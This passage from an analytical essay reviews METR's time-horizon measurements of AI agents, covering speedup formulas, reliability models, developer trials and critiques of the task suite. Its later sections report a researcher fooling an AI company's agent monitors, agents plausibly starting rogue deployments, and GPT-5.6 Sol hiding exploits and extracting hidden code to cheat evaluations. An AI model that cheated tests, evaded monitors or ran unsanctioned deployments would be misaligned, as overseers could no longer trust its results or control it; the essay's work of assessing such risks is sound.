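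Computer scientists call the underlying rule Amdahl's law. Suppose people still do a share *f* of the original work and AI does the rest *a* times as fast as they would. Then

$$\text{speedup} = \frac{1}{f + \dfrac{1-f}{a}} \;\le\; \frac{1}{f}$$

Even if AI did its part instantly, the speedup could not exceed one divided by the share that people still do.

| Share of work people still do | Highest possible speedup | Speedup if AI does the rest 20 times as fast |
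|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 1.9 |
| 33% | 3 | 2.7 |
| 20% | 5 | 4.2 |
| 10% | 10 | 6.9 |
| 5% | 20 | 10.3 |

Failures leave more of the work to people, and METR expected them to be frequent on day-long tasks. Suppose someone spends a tenth of the original time checking each result and redoes the failures by hand. If the agent succeeds 80% of the time, people still do 30% of the work, and the speedup is at most 3.3-fold. A tenfold speedup would be possible if the agent succeeded 95% of the time and checking took at most 5% of the original time.

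The weak point is METR's estimate that review takes 10% of the time, which assumes that people keep reading the code in detail. A company in a hurry might stop reading most of it and rely on automatic tests or other AI systems, accepting more mistakes in return for speed.

The formula also assumes that the mix of work stays the same. But researchers can do more of whatever AI has sped up, for example by running an extra experiment instead of thinking longer about which one to run. Kwa (2026) examined this in an analysis that some of his METR colleagues disagree with. Anthropic had reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as between 2021 and 2024. If coding had taken half their time and the other half were a strict bottleneck, an efficient company could have used at most twice as much code.

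Kwa therefore prefers the standard Cobb-Douglas model from economics, in which more of one input can partly make up for less of another. If researchers spent a share *β* of their time on coding and now produce *M* times as much code, their total output is multiplied by *M* to the power *β*. With a share of one half, eight times as much code multiplies output by 2.8. The model sets no fixed limit on output, but at that share a tenfold increase would require 100 times as much code.

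Some of Anthropic's extra code may be wordy or barely useful, so Kwa estimates that coding agents gave a speedup of about 2.5 times. He assumed that AI didn't help with anything else, so the figure is probably too low. His estimate covers the end of METR's forecast period, but for a different company. It suggests that METR was right to expect much less than a tenfold speedup by then, even if the limit is less strict than the formula implies.

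It is less clear that danger begins at tenfold. Progress in AI depends on computing power as well as researchers, and Kwa uses a rough formula from Ryan Greenblatt to combine them:

$$\text{overall speedup} = (\text{researcher speedup})^{0.55} \times (\text{growth in computing power})^{0.45}$$

If computing power stayed the same, researchers working ten times as fast would make progress only about 3.5 times as fast. But computing power is growing too. Kwa gives the example of a company that makes its researchers 3.5 times as fast while its computing power grows eightfold in two years. By this formula, the company would make progress about five times as fast, even though its researchers would be well short of METR's tenfold threshold.

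METR's definition also includes any other way of setting off very rapid progress, so such a case might count. But the argument about review time covers only the tenfold speedup, and METR offers no comparable calculation for very rapid progress with a smaller speedup.

### Why rogue replication needs reliability

METR judges the risk of rogue replication without a formula. It expects that evading police and fraud-prevention teams would require much greater reliability and operations much more complex than its test tasks. It also expects agents to do worse in the real world than on benchmarks. For these reasons, it considers rogue replication very unlikely for models whose development stays on trend.

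The time horizon is only loosely connected to this argument. METR's tasks have no opponent, while a fraud team that notices a suspicious payment can change its methods and look for similar payments. An agent that can do 20 hours of programming undisturbed might fail at a much shorter job when someone is trying to stop it. METR doesn't say how long an agent's time horizon on ordinary software work would have to be before it could keep operating against such opponents, and it has no data to work that out.

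METR's emphasis on reliability makes sense if one mistake can end the whole operation, but less so if many copies of a model can try at once and only one has to survive. If each copy had a 1% chance of surviving, independent of the others, the chance that at least one of 100 copies survived would be 63%. The true chance could be far lower, because copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes and investigators who catch one copy learn how to find the others. Even so, an unreliable model could still be dangerous if enough copies of it try.

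### Do agents do worse in real work?

Both arguments rely on METR's view that benchmarks overstate agents' abilities, which lets METR treat a 20-hour time horizon as a rough upper limit on real-world ability. METR had seen agents solve many hour-long programming tasks but make catastrophic errors when stocking a vending machine or organizing a simple party.

One likely reason for the gap is that developers train models extensively on tasks that a program can score, and METR's tasks can be scored this way. Kwa wrote in a note for METR that a benchmark would have to be more realistic than the developers' own training tasks to avoid overstating real-world ability, and that this is hard to achieve.

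METR's best-known evidence is a randomized trial from the first half of 2025. Experienced open-source developers listed tasks they planned to do in their own projects, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for each one. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39% longer, but METR reports that the developers believed AI was making them faster. The best models at the time had time horizons of about an hour, and many of the tasks took people about that long.

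METR's *Research Update* (2025), published that August, looked for the cause by giving an agent based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet 18 tasks from two of the projects in the trial. The tasks had taken the projects' developers 1.3 hours on average. The agent's code passed the developers' own tests 38% of the time, close to what the agent's one-hour time horizon would predict. The tasks were therefore no harder for the agent than METR's benchmark tasks.

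The researchers also reviewed 15 of the agent's solutions by hand and found none that the projects could have accepted without changes. Four of the 15 had passed every test, but none of those four included adequate tests of its own, and three had poor documentation. METR estimated that fixing these four would take an average of 26 minutes each, about a third of the time the original work took. By the speedup formula, an agent that always left a third of the work to people could make them at most three times as fast, even if its code passed every test.

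The study is small, and the repair times are rough guesses by people who hadn't written the original code. Both projects are large and have strict standards, while an AI researcher may need code for only one experiment. The gap could be much smaller for such work. The agent also used a basic scaffold and got no feedback.

METR (2026) later found the same pattern with newer agents, dating from mid-2024 to the second half of 2025. Maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the agents' code that passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified, a popular benchmark based on real programming problems. METR does not consider this a fundamental limit, because the agents had no chance to respond to criticism as a human developer would.

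The evidence on developers' speed changed more. METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025, with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones, and reported the results in February. The returning developers took 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new developers took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero effect, but METR thinks both results probably underestimate how much AI speeds developers up.

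Many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One developer avoided submitting work that AI could finish in two hours but that would otherwise take 20. Lower pay, $50 an hour instead of $150, probably made the problem worse. Some developers also ran several agents at once, so their time on any one task was hard to measure.

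METR concluded that recent models were materially speeding up developers, though it could no longer use its trial to measure by how much. This weakens the case in the Codex-Max report, which cited the slowdown from early 2025 when judging models that OpenAI might build by spring 2026. METR was already running the second trial when it published that report.

The conclusion about a tenfold speedup doesn't depend on the slowdown, though. A developer who takes 18% less time works about 1.2 times as fast, and even one who takes 38% less time works only about 1.6 times as fast. The missing tasks could raise these figures considerably, but a tenfold average across all of a developer's work would be extraordinary.

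METR's general premise has weaker support. Its studies show that in 2025 models' work could pass tests without being useful, but they don't establish a fixed correction that METR can apply to later models. The gap might shrink if developers learned to train models on work that programs can't score, for example by having other models judge it. The web browser and C compiler that Cotra cited also show that people don't have an advantage over models on every real project. Some dangerous work might be as easy to specify precisely as those projects were.

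### Which success rate matters

METR uses a 50% success rate mainly because it is the easiest to estimate. No one has shown that danger begins at that rate. Some harmful projects might need an agent that almost never fails, while others might need only an occasional success.

The Oxford researcher Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple way to convert between success rates. He assumed that an agent has the same chance of failing during each minute of work, measured by how long the work takes a person. Its chance of completing a task of length *t* is then

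$$p(t) = 2^{-t/h}$$

where *h* is the 50% time horizon. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. An agent with a 50% chance of getting through Monday's work has a 25% chance of getting through Monday's and Tuesday's.

This would happen if a task were a chain of steps and failing any step meant failing the task. Under this model, the 80% time horizon is about a third of the 50% horizon, the 90% horizon a seventh, and the 99% horizon a seventieth. If time horizons double every seven months, agents reach 99% reliability on tasks of a given length about four years after they reach 50%. If they double every four months, the delay is about two years.

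In February 2026, Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, said he no longer believed the failure rate was constant. Gus Hamilton had fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, which allows the rate to change:

$$p(t) = 2^{-(t/h)^k}$$

When *k* is 1, this is Ord's original model. Hamilton found values of about 0.6 for most AI agents, so their failure rate falls as a task goes on. They do better than Ord's original model predicts on tasks longer than their 50% time horizon, and worse on shorter ones.

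The table below applies both models to an agent with a 50% time horizon of 20 hours. For comparison, it includes METR's logistic curve with the slope calculated earlier for Codex-Max.

| | Constant failure rate | Falling failure rate (*k* = 0.6) | METR's curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task length at 99% success | 17 minutes | 1 minute | 4.5 minutes |
| Task length at 90% success | 3 hours | 52 minutes | 1.4 hours |
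| Task length at 80% success | 6.4 hours | 3 hours | 3.7 hours |
| Task length at 10% success | 66 hours | 148 hours | 290 hours |
| Chance of success on a 160-hour task | 0.4% | 9% | 15% |

All three curves give the same 50% time horizon, but they differ widely for very high success rates and very long tasks. On a task that takes a person a month of full-time work, the predicted chance of success ranges from one in 250 to about one in seven. We can't tell from the data which curve is right. Hamilton found that METR's curve fits slightly better than the Weibull, while Ord slightly prefers the Weibull because he found it more plausible before seeing the data. According to Ord, the 99% time horizons of these two curves differ by a factor of 20 in Hamilton's fits.

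A low success rate is enough if an agent can try many times and something reliably picks out the successes. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p* and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

as *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) sets out. Five attempts at 50% give a 97% chance. Even an agent that succeeds only 10% of the time has a 65% chance of at least one success in ten attempts. Given cheap attempts and a good checker, the bottom of an agent's success curve may therefore matter more than its middle.

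Real attempts at a task are not independent, because an agent often fails for the same reason each time. GPT-5 never solved about a third of the tasks near its time horizon, so unlimited retries of the same kind would have raised its success rate on tasks of that length from about half to at most about two thirds.

Models also differ in consistency. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) reports tests in which models attempted each of 507 business tasks 20 times. Kimi-K3 succeeded at least once on 94% of the tasks but all 20 times on only 18%. GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 58% of single attempts and all 20 times on 47% of the tasks. If every attempt had had an independent 58% chance of success, it would have succeeded all 20 times on only about one task in 50,000. GPT-6 Astra is therefore much better suited to work that nobody checks, though Kimi-K3 gains a great deal from a good checker.

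Programs can check some AI research well, for example by timing a piece of code or measuring how well a trained model predicts text. For such work, METR's 50% time horizon may understate what a company can get from an agent. But in METR's study of usable code, even the solutions that passed every test needed repairs. More attempts would have produced more code that passed the tests, and people would still have had to fix it. The choice of research question is even harder to check, because it may take months to learn whether the choice was good.

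An unsupervised operation needs much higher reliability at each step. If it has 100 steps and any failure is final, an agent that gets each step right 99% of the time finishes only 37% of the time. At 99.9%, it finishes 90% of the time. This supports METR's view that rogue replication is demanding, unless the agent can recover from mistakes, for example by noticing a failed payment and using another account.

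METR's success curves can't show how well agents recover from mistakes. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* proves that the failure rate can appear to fall simply because a suite mixes easy tasks with hard ones. The curve for the whole suite could look the same even if the agent became more likely to fail the longer it worked on a task. This applies to any agent whose 80% time horizon is less than a quarter of its 50% time horizon, as Codex-Max's was.

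Steps can also become harder when they belong to a longer task. In one of the paper's experiments, Qwen3-8B, a small open model, worked through chains of simple arithmetic. It got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 attempts when the task ended there, but in only 573 of 800 when the same steps began a 48-step task. Later tests showed that most of the effect came from the longer lists of numbers in the model's instructions. Stronger agents may not have this weakness, but multiplying success rates from short tasks could overstate how well an agent would do on a long one.

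METR could avoid some of this guesswork by measuring very high reliability directly, but its suite is far too small. In his note for METR, Kwa estimates that measuring a 99% time horizon would take about 300 highly varied tasks in each range of task lengths, with fewer than 1% of them faulty. Even the enlarged suite has fewer tasks than that in total, and about 4% of the tasks METR used for Codex-Max were faulty. If 2% of the tasks were impossible, even a perfect agent would score 98%, and METR would estimate its 99% time horizon at zero.

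## What depends on using one suite of tasks

METR measured GPT-5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max on one suite of 170 tasks, called TH1. A different suite would have given different time horizons. In January 2026, METR replaced TH1 with TH1.1 and measured 14 of its 33 models again, so readers can compare the results from the two suites.

### How the results changed with the tasks

METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53. Of the revised tasks, 27 got a new definition, 13 got a new figure for how long humans take, and 13 got both. All the added tasks were HCAST tasks that METR had left out of the original study but that later passed its quality checks. Most of the removals and revisions dealt with confusing instructions, scoring errors or tasks that made cheating easy.

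That leaves 102 tasks unchanged, but 66 of them are probably the SWAA tasks, which hardly matter for recent models. If so, METR had added or revised 126 of the 162 longer tasks, so for recent models TH1.1 was close to a new test built by the same people.

| Model | TH1 estimate (minutes) | TH1 95% interval | TH1.1 estimate (minutes) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 5.4 | 2.5 to 10.3 | 3.5 | −35% |
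| GPT-4 (November 2023 version) | 8.5 | 4.0 to 16.1 | 3.6 | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 28 to 94 | 60 | +7% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 | 44 to 144 | 101 | +18% |
| o3 | 94 | 48 to 165 | 121 | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 68 to 281 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 110 to 1,268 | 320 | +11% |

Six of these seven new estimates are inside the old confidence intervals, and the seventh, for the later GPT-4, is just outside. That is mildly reassuring about the intervals, but it isn't a hard test, because they are so wide and the two suites share many tasks.

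METR changed its evaluation software at the same time, but this explains little of the difference. On the new tasks, o3's time horizon was 116 minutes with the old software and 119 minutes in a matching run with the new software. METR attributes the changes mainly to the tasks and to random variation between runs.

Changing the tasks from TH1 to TH1.1 raised GPT-5's time horizon by 55%, slightly more than the increase from o3 to GPT-5 on TH1. Some of that increase may come from fixing faulty tasks, which was one purpose of the revision. Removing seven faulty tasks from TH1 had already raised GPT-5's time horizon by about 28%.

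Switching from TH1 to TH1.1 changed how models compared with each other. Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon was 2.1 times GPT-5's on TH1, but 1.5 times on TH1.1. The time horizons of the two OpenAI models from 2025 rose by 29% and 55%, while those of the three Anthropic models rose by between 7% and 18%. If the new tasks had simply been easier, every model's time horizon would have risen by a similar factor. With only five models, the difference could be chance, but it could also mean that the new tasks suit one company's training better than the other's.

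The drop for GPT-4 is less dramatic than it looks. Both versions have time horizons in or near the range where Nguyen and Fithian found that task length hardly affects difficulty, so a slightly lower success rate can shorten the time horizon by several minutes.

METR calls the shift in difficulty between the two suites a natural consequence of adding tasks without a rigid rule for choosing them. Without such a rule, it is hard to say what larger body of work the suite represents. Kwa concedes in his January 2026 note for METR that the distribution behind the suite is not very well defined and that different reasonable ways of extending it could produce quite different trends.

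The new suite had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, up from 14 in TH1, but METR had measured human times for only 5 of them, compared with 6 in TH1.

### Fourteen tasks with public topics

The month before METR released TH1.1, the researcher Shashwat Goel objected in *How to game the METR plot* that a handful of tasks had shaped the discussion of AI in 2025. The best models' time horizons that year were mostly between one and four hours, and METR had only 14 tasks of that length.

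Goel's example is Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose time horizon METR first estimated at 59 minutes. The model succeeded about 60% of the time on tasks of one to two hours, which would suggest a longer time horizon, but it failed every task between two and four hours. METR had only six tasks in that range, most of them cybersecurity contests. Goel suspects that Anthropic had avoided training the model on cybersecurity because the skill is dangerous. If he is right, Anthropic's caution about cybersecurity lowered the estimate of the model's time horizon for software work in general.

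Claude 3.7 Sonnet's estimate rose by only four minutes on the larger suite, TH1.1, which is some evidence that a few odd tasks had not badly distorted it. Still, Barry's note for METR supports the general concern. Tasks differ in topic and messiness as well as length, so the kind that happens to be common at a given length strongly affects the result.

Goel's second complaint is that METR had published a description of every HCAST task. A developer who wanted a longer time horizon could write training problems on the same topics, or buy them from a contractor. He doesn't accuse anyone of doing this deliberately. Companies have other reasons to train models on machine learning and cybersecurity, and OpenAI had said it was targeting such skills in its Codex models. He argues that METR measures the skills developers are working on hardest, so its results may not extend to other skills.

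Keeping the tasks private doesn't solve this problem. Barry found that most models' 50% time horizons barely changed without the public tasks, which is good evidence that they had not simply memorized published solutions. But practice on similar problems would improve a model's results on private tasks too, and Barry's comparison would not reveal that improvement.

If a developer neglects a topic that is common in the suite, the model's time horizon will understate what it can do on other work, and METR could underestimate the risk. Heavy training on the suite's topics is less worrying for a judgment of low risk, because it makes a model look more capable than it is at other work.

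Goel also argued that METR's method produces exponential growth almost automatically. He took only the models' overall scores, assumed the same slope for all of them, and got nearly the same trend. A METR employee replied that many other curves give the same trend, because the tasks are spread fairly evenly on a logarithmic scale of length and the models' raw scores have improved at a steady rate. The method does turn steady gains in score into exponential growth in hours. But as another commenter pointed out, it doesn't make the gains steady; if models had stopped improving for a year, the chart would have shown it.

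METR's staff conceded the main point. Someone who co-wrote the original paper commented under Goel's post that the limited number and distribution of tasks was "definitely near the top of the list" of ways people overrate or misread time horizons. In his note, Kwa wrote that the suite's size had been fine at first but was becoming a problem because METR lacked tasks longer than two hours.

### Unrealistic tasks and unrepresentative people

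In *Against the METR graph* (2026), the writer Nathan Witkin goes much further than Goel. He argues that the flaws in METR's work compound unpredictably and that nobody can draw meaningful conclusions from it.

He begins with five differences between METR's tasks and real work, all of which METR's own paper lists:

- A program scores every task, which leaves little room for open-ended work or value judgments.
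- The agent never has to cooperate or compete with other agents.
- Few tasks require careful use of a limited resource.
- A single mistake is rarely costly.
- The surroundings seldom change unless the agent changes them.

METR also rated its longer tasks for messiness, and in the original study no model succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half. Witkin thinks this should have been the main result, because those tasks are the most like real work. That is a fair criticism of how people read the chart. But a low success rate at one point in time doesn't show how fast models are improving on messy tasks, and the study's models date from March 2025 or earlier.

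Kwa accepts most of what Witkin says about realism. He writes that METR's tasks are self-contained and need little background knowledge, whereas most projects that take people months require collaboration. None of the tasks involves a back-and-forth with a person. He also admits a possible selection bias that Witkin doesn't mention. METR mostly builds tasks that models can't do yet but might manage within a year or two. A suite built this way will contain few tasks that models won't be able to do for a decade, so models may improve faster on it than on work in general.

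Witkin's argument about leaked solutions is weaker. He matched 35 of the suite's 46 HCAST task families to METR's published list and found that 11 contained tasks with public solutions, while another 10 contained tasks that were public without their solutions. He concludes that models had an unfair advantage on up to two thirds of the HCAST tasks. Barry counted tasks instead of families in TH1.1 and found public solutions for 28 of 157 HCAST tasks, a much smaller share. His comparison suggests that these solutions gave most models little advantage.

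Most of Witkin's essay is about the people whose times METR used. METR found them mainly through its employees' professional networks. It had 286 successful attempts at the 97 HCAST tasks in the original suite, or about three per task. METR paid people by the hour and gave a speed bonus only to the fastest person on each task. Witkin argues that most of them therefore earned more by working slowly. That isn't clear, because each success also earned a bonus, so someone who could start another task right away had a reason to finish quickly.

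Witkin's best evidence comes from a small test in METR's own paper. The engineers who maintained METR's code resolved real issues in it 5 to 18 times as fast as outsiders did. Witkin argues that it is misleading to credit a model with five hours of human work for a task that a specialist could do in one.

METR chose this standard because it wants to time competent people who are new to the task, so the gap is mostly a matter of definition. But it is far larger than the figure in Kwa's note, which says that different conventions for human times could change time horizons by more than 1.25 times. Anyone who reads "five hours" as an experienced employee's time could be wrong by a factor of five or more.

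Supporters of METR often reply that such errors don't affect the trend, because they stretch every time horizon by the same factor. Witkin doubts this. Specialist knowledge might save hours on a long task but almost nothing on a short one. Suppose specialists needed a fifth of the recorded time on eight-hour tasks but the full time on one-minute tasks. Progress from one minute to eight hours, about nine doublings, would then really be progress from one minute to 96 minutes, or between six and seven doublings. A doubling time of seven months would become about nine and a half months.

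The error could also go the other way. METR watched recordings of 50 attempts and found that on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people spent between 25% and 75% of their time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer. Excluding that time would shorten the short tasks most and make growth look faster. ErnestScribbler's reanalysis doesn't settle this question.

METR did not comment on Witkin's arguments before his essay appeared. Most of his arguments imply that the models are less capable than METR believed, which would make its judgments of low risk more cautious than it realized. His case is stronger against people who use the chart to predict that AI will soon replace most office workers.

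### Does a longer task mean a harder one?

In *The latest AI scaling graph* (2025), the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis object to measuring difficulty in time. They praise METR's tasks as diverse, challenging and carefully made, but they think the hours on the chart are arbitrary because the time a task takes depends on many things besides its difficulty.

Marcus and Davis use word counting as one example, since the time it takes a person depends almost entirely on the length of the passage. They argue that one could probably assemble a reasonable set of word-counting and question-answering tasks that take people 30 seconds on average, and another that takes 20 minutes, with GPT-4 getting half of each right. GPT-4's time horizon would then be 30 seconds or 20 minutes, depending on which set was used. They also cite songwriting. Bob Dylan wrote some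 songs in an afternoon, while Leonard Cohen worked on "Hallelujah" on and off for half a decade. Deborah Raji, who studies how people evaluate AI systems, has also questioned whether a task that takes longer is necessarily harder.

They are right that tasks that take people longer are not necessarily harder for a machine. A commenter on Goel's post gave a simpler example. Multiplying two long numbers takes a person much longer than multiplying two short ones. A calculator does both equally well until the answer no longer fits on its display, so it has no meaningful time horizon for multiplication.

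Researchers can check whether the link exists for a particular set of tasks, however. Nguyen and Fithian split the validity of time horizons into five questions. Three concern whether the tasks represent real work, whether a single number can describe a model's ability, and whether human time has a clear meaning and METR measured it well. Most critics focus on these three, but Nguyen and Fithian assume favorable answers to them. They test the other two: whether human time predicts AI success, and whether it does so equally well at every length. On METR's suite, they find that human time predicts success strongly overall, apart from the flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes.

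A commenter on Goel's post ran a rougher check that left out the very short SWAA tasks, which Goel suspected of creating the pattern. The models' average success rate still fell by about 7.6 percentage points with each doubling of task length, compared with 7.2 points on the full suite. But length explained only 51% of the variation between tasks, down from 83%. One of the paper's authors replied that length explains less of the variation whenever the range of lengths shrinks. If every task took 47 minutes, length would explain nothing, even if longer tasks were harder.

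Longer tasks in METR's software suite are generally harder, though tasks of the same length still vary widely in difficulty. Marcus and Davis also object that software may not resemble any other kind of work. Testing that objection requires evidence from outside software.

### Time horizons outside METR's suite

METR looked for such evidence itself. *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?*, which it published in July 2025, estimated time horizons on nine existing benchmarks from scores that were already public. Where METR had only a model's overall score, it assumed that the model's success rate fell with task length as steeply as on METR's own suite.

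| Kind of work | Time horizon of the best models | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Software, competitive programming, mathematics contests, science questions | 50 to more than 200 minutes | 2 to 6 months |
| Using a computer through its screen or a web browser | 40 to 100 times shorter | similar |
| Self-driving (Tesla) | not comparable | about 20 months |
| Answering questions about videos | not meaningful | not meaningful |

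METR's suite was in the middle of the first group, which is the best evidence against the claim that its trend was specific to one set of tasks. Time horizons grew exponentially or slightly faster in every domain where the researchers could measure a trend.

The level of ability varied much more across types of task than the rate of growth did. A model that could do 100-minute programming tasks half the time would have had the same success rate on computer-use tasks of only one to two and a half minutes. In one computer-use benchmark, more than 75% of the failures that its creators examined involved clicking in the wrong place. At a doubling time of four months, closing the gap between computer use and programming would take about two years, which fits METR's estimate that computer use was roughly two years behind. Kwa's note gives a more extreme case, putting Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon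 for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes.

METR couldn't calculate a sensible time horizon for questions about videos. Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model, answered 82% of questions correctly for videos under two minutes and 67% for videos of 30 to 60 minutes. If that slow decline continued, its success rate would reach 50% only for videos more than 16 hours long. But answering a question about a long video may require watching only a few moments of it, so questions about longer videos don't necessarily take more steps to answer.

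Price was also a poor predictor of success on a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, where OpenAI's o1 did about equally well on cheap and expensive ones. METR found this surprising, because a job's price should reflect the hours it takes, and the work resembles METR's own tasks. Six months later, Kwa wrote that he still didn't know the reason.

In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger test on ordinary office work. They collected more than 6,000 text-based tasks from a US government list of what people do in their jobs, gave them to 41 language models, and had experienced workers judge whether a manager would accept the result without changes. The models succeeded 60% of the time. Their success rate fell only slightly on longer tasks, from 60% to about 53% when a task took people ten times as long. On the curve worked out earlier for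 Codex-Max, the same increase in length would reduce the success rate from 60% to 18%.

In about half of the job families, Mertens and colleagues found no statistically significant link between a task's length and a model's success, so a time horizon means very little for that work. On their overall curve, raising a model's success rate from 60% to 62% doubles the length of task it can do at a given success rate. This is why they reported a doubling time of 2.7 months, faster than most of METR's estimates, even though the success rate rose by only 8 to 10 percentage points a year.

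The two results are not directly comparable. Mertens and colleagues tested models on written responses to tasks that GPT-4 had judged suitable for a language model, whereas METR's agents have to get a long series of actions right. The workers also reported how long a task takes instead of being timed, and random errors in those reports would flatten the curve. Even so, a difference this large suggests that Marcus, Davis and Raji were right to doubt that task length measures difficulty everywhere.

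METR's comparison of benchmarks also excluded some of these cases from its main analysis, namely benchmarks on which doubling the task length made little difference to most models' performance. This was sensible because a time horizon would have been meaningless for them, but it means METR found agreement only among benchmarks that already behaved somewhat like its own suite.

On the website of Transformer, the AI publication that ran Witkin's essay, a reader cited METR's comparison as a reply to him. Witkin answered that the other benchmarks have the same faults, since many use guesses for human times, the tasks are just as artificial, and AI companies train hard for all of them. METR's researchers had said much the same. For mathematics, they relied on times that Kwa recorded while doing 28 problems himself, and they expected benchmark tasks to be easier than real work in the same field.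 The benchmarks therefore count as fewer than nine independent confirmations, though it would be odd if shared faults alone had produced such similar growth in fields as different as programming and chemistry questions.

### What a narrow suite could miss

A model can be far better at one thing than its general ability suggests. METR's comparison of domains mentions an observation that chess engines plausibly have time horizons of years. Such an engine would fail every task in METR's suite, so a system with a short time horizon on software tasks can still have a long one in another field.

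METR's judgments of low risk can hold despite this problem if the dangerous activity requires strong software skills. A model that keeps failing at engineering can't automate AI research, however good it is at other things. A suite of software tasks is therefore well suited to ruling out AI research automation, at least while time horizons are short.

The 2025 suite becomes less useful once models are good at engineering, because other skills, such as choosing a promising research question, then limit how much research they can automate. In November 2026, METR added tasks that require judgment to its evaluations, along with the harder tasks that Kinniment and colleagues used to update the time horizons. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models had to design new AI evaluations in one of the judgment tasks,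 and METR's staff found none of the designs useful. In another, models were worse than people at rating philosophical arguments. The 2025 suite could not detect this weakness because a program scored every task. A forecast based on that suite alone would have made research automation look closer than it was.

Rogue replication is the harder case. An agent that had to rent servers, open accounts and earn money might need only modest programming ability, along with skill at using websites and dealing with people. In 2025, poor computer use was probably an obstacle. That was reassuring, but METR's time horizons didn't measure computer use, and the obstacle was shrinking by half every few months, so it wouldn't last long. An AI company could also remove it suddenly by training a model to click accurately, with little effect on the model's software time horizon. A rogue agent would also face most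 of the difficulties on Witkin's list, which METR's tasks largely leave out.

The agreement between benchmarks is evidence only about skills similar to those METR compared. It is a good reason to expect fast growth in another field where a program can check the answers. But none of the benchmarks required an agent to manage staff, win a stranger's trust or outwit an investigator. METR's researchers also noted that they had very few examples of fields where AI was still weak, and they could not say whether such fields would catch up quickly or stay behind.

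## When models outran the task suite

By spring 2026, the best models could do most of METR's longest tasks at least some of the time. Arguing that a model poses low risk requires an upper limit on what it can do, and a task suite can't provide one if the model can do nearly all of the tasks. METR had seen an early sign of this problem in November 2025, when its imaginary composite agent scored 15 hours 35 minutes.

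### Claude Mythos Preview

METR tested an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in March 2026 and put its 50% time horizon at at least 16 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. Only five of the 228 tasks in TH1.1 take people that long. METR added the model to its time horizons page on May 8 and declined to give exact figures above 16 hours.

METR's best estimate is "16 hours or more", but the true figure could be lower because the interval starts at 8.5 hours. With METR's standard six attempts per task, the five longest tasks produce 30 results. A model that learned to do one more of the five would raise its success rate on them by 20 percentage points.

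METR could not have repeated its November argument with these numbers. Six months of growth plus the 60-day allowance for unreleased models is about eight months, enough for two doublings at a four-month doubling time. The projection would rise from 16 hours to 64, or to 220 hours if it started from the upper end of the interval. METR had said that 20 hours was below the dangerous level but had not said how far below, so it had nothing to compare these figures with.

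Models' abilities had also become very uneven. According to METR's progress report for March to June 2026, agents could complete software projects that would take experts days or weeks when progress was easy to verify, such as rewriting an existing program, finding security flaws or making code faster. In MirrorCode, a benchmark that METR built with the research group Epoch AI, an agent has to recreate a complex program in a different programming language without seeing the original code. Agents completed some tasks in it that would take people weeks. They were much weaker at strategic judgment, stealth and predicting what an opponent would do. A single time horizon doesn't show this difference, which matters greatly for both of METR's precursors.

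### From single models to whole companies

METR's broadest response was its Frontier Risk Report, published on May 19, 2026. It covered February and March and judged four companies instead of one model. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to non-public information about how the companies used these models.

The report asked about "rogue deployments", in which agents run on their own without people's knowledge or permission. This is close to rogue replication, but METR was looking at agents already at work inside an AI company. It reached three conclusions:

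- Agents inside these companies plausibly had both the ability and the motive to start a minimal rogue deployment.
- They could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation, or kept it going against a determined effort to shut it down.
- More robust rogue deployments would become substantially more plausible in the coming months.

In November 2025, METR argued that models lacked the abilities for rogue replication. By May 2026, it thought agents could plausibly take the first step. Its reassurance then depended partly on how the company would respond, because an agent that can't survive an active investigation may still last a long time without one.

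METR therefore needed evidence about companies' safeguards. One of its researchers worked inside Anthropic for several weeks, playing a misbehaving AI and trying to get past the software that monitors the company's agents. The researcher disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort, but monitors that could also read the researcher's notes and brainstorming would have caught the attempt almost immediately. METR concluded that it would be very hard for current models to do the same, because they have to write out their reasoning on difficult tasks.

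That conclusion holds only as long as the written reasoning reflects the model's actual thinking. METR had some technical grounds for trusting it, since each company's most capable model could not reason at length without writing the reasoning down. METR also relied on the companies' statements that they had not intentionally trained the reasoning to look legible.

METR relied little on time horizons in this assessment. It drew on six benchmarks, eight open-ended challenges, and what the companies told it about their use of agents. The challenges ranged from hacking METR's own infrastructure to working out how to imitate sunlight. This evidence gave a much fuller picture than one task suite could, but METR had no formula for combining it, so readers can't recalculate the verdict as they can the Codex-Max projection.

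### GPT-5.6 Sol: three estimates from one set of runs

METR tried again to measure a time horizon in June 2026, this time for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on TH1.1. Cheating was a bigger problem than the task suite's ceiling. METR detected cheating more often in this model than in any other public model it had run with its ReAct scaffold. The model sometimes hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to learn what the secret tests contained. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer.

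METR calculated the time horizon in three ways:

| How METR treated cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | more than 270 hours | not given |

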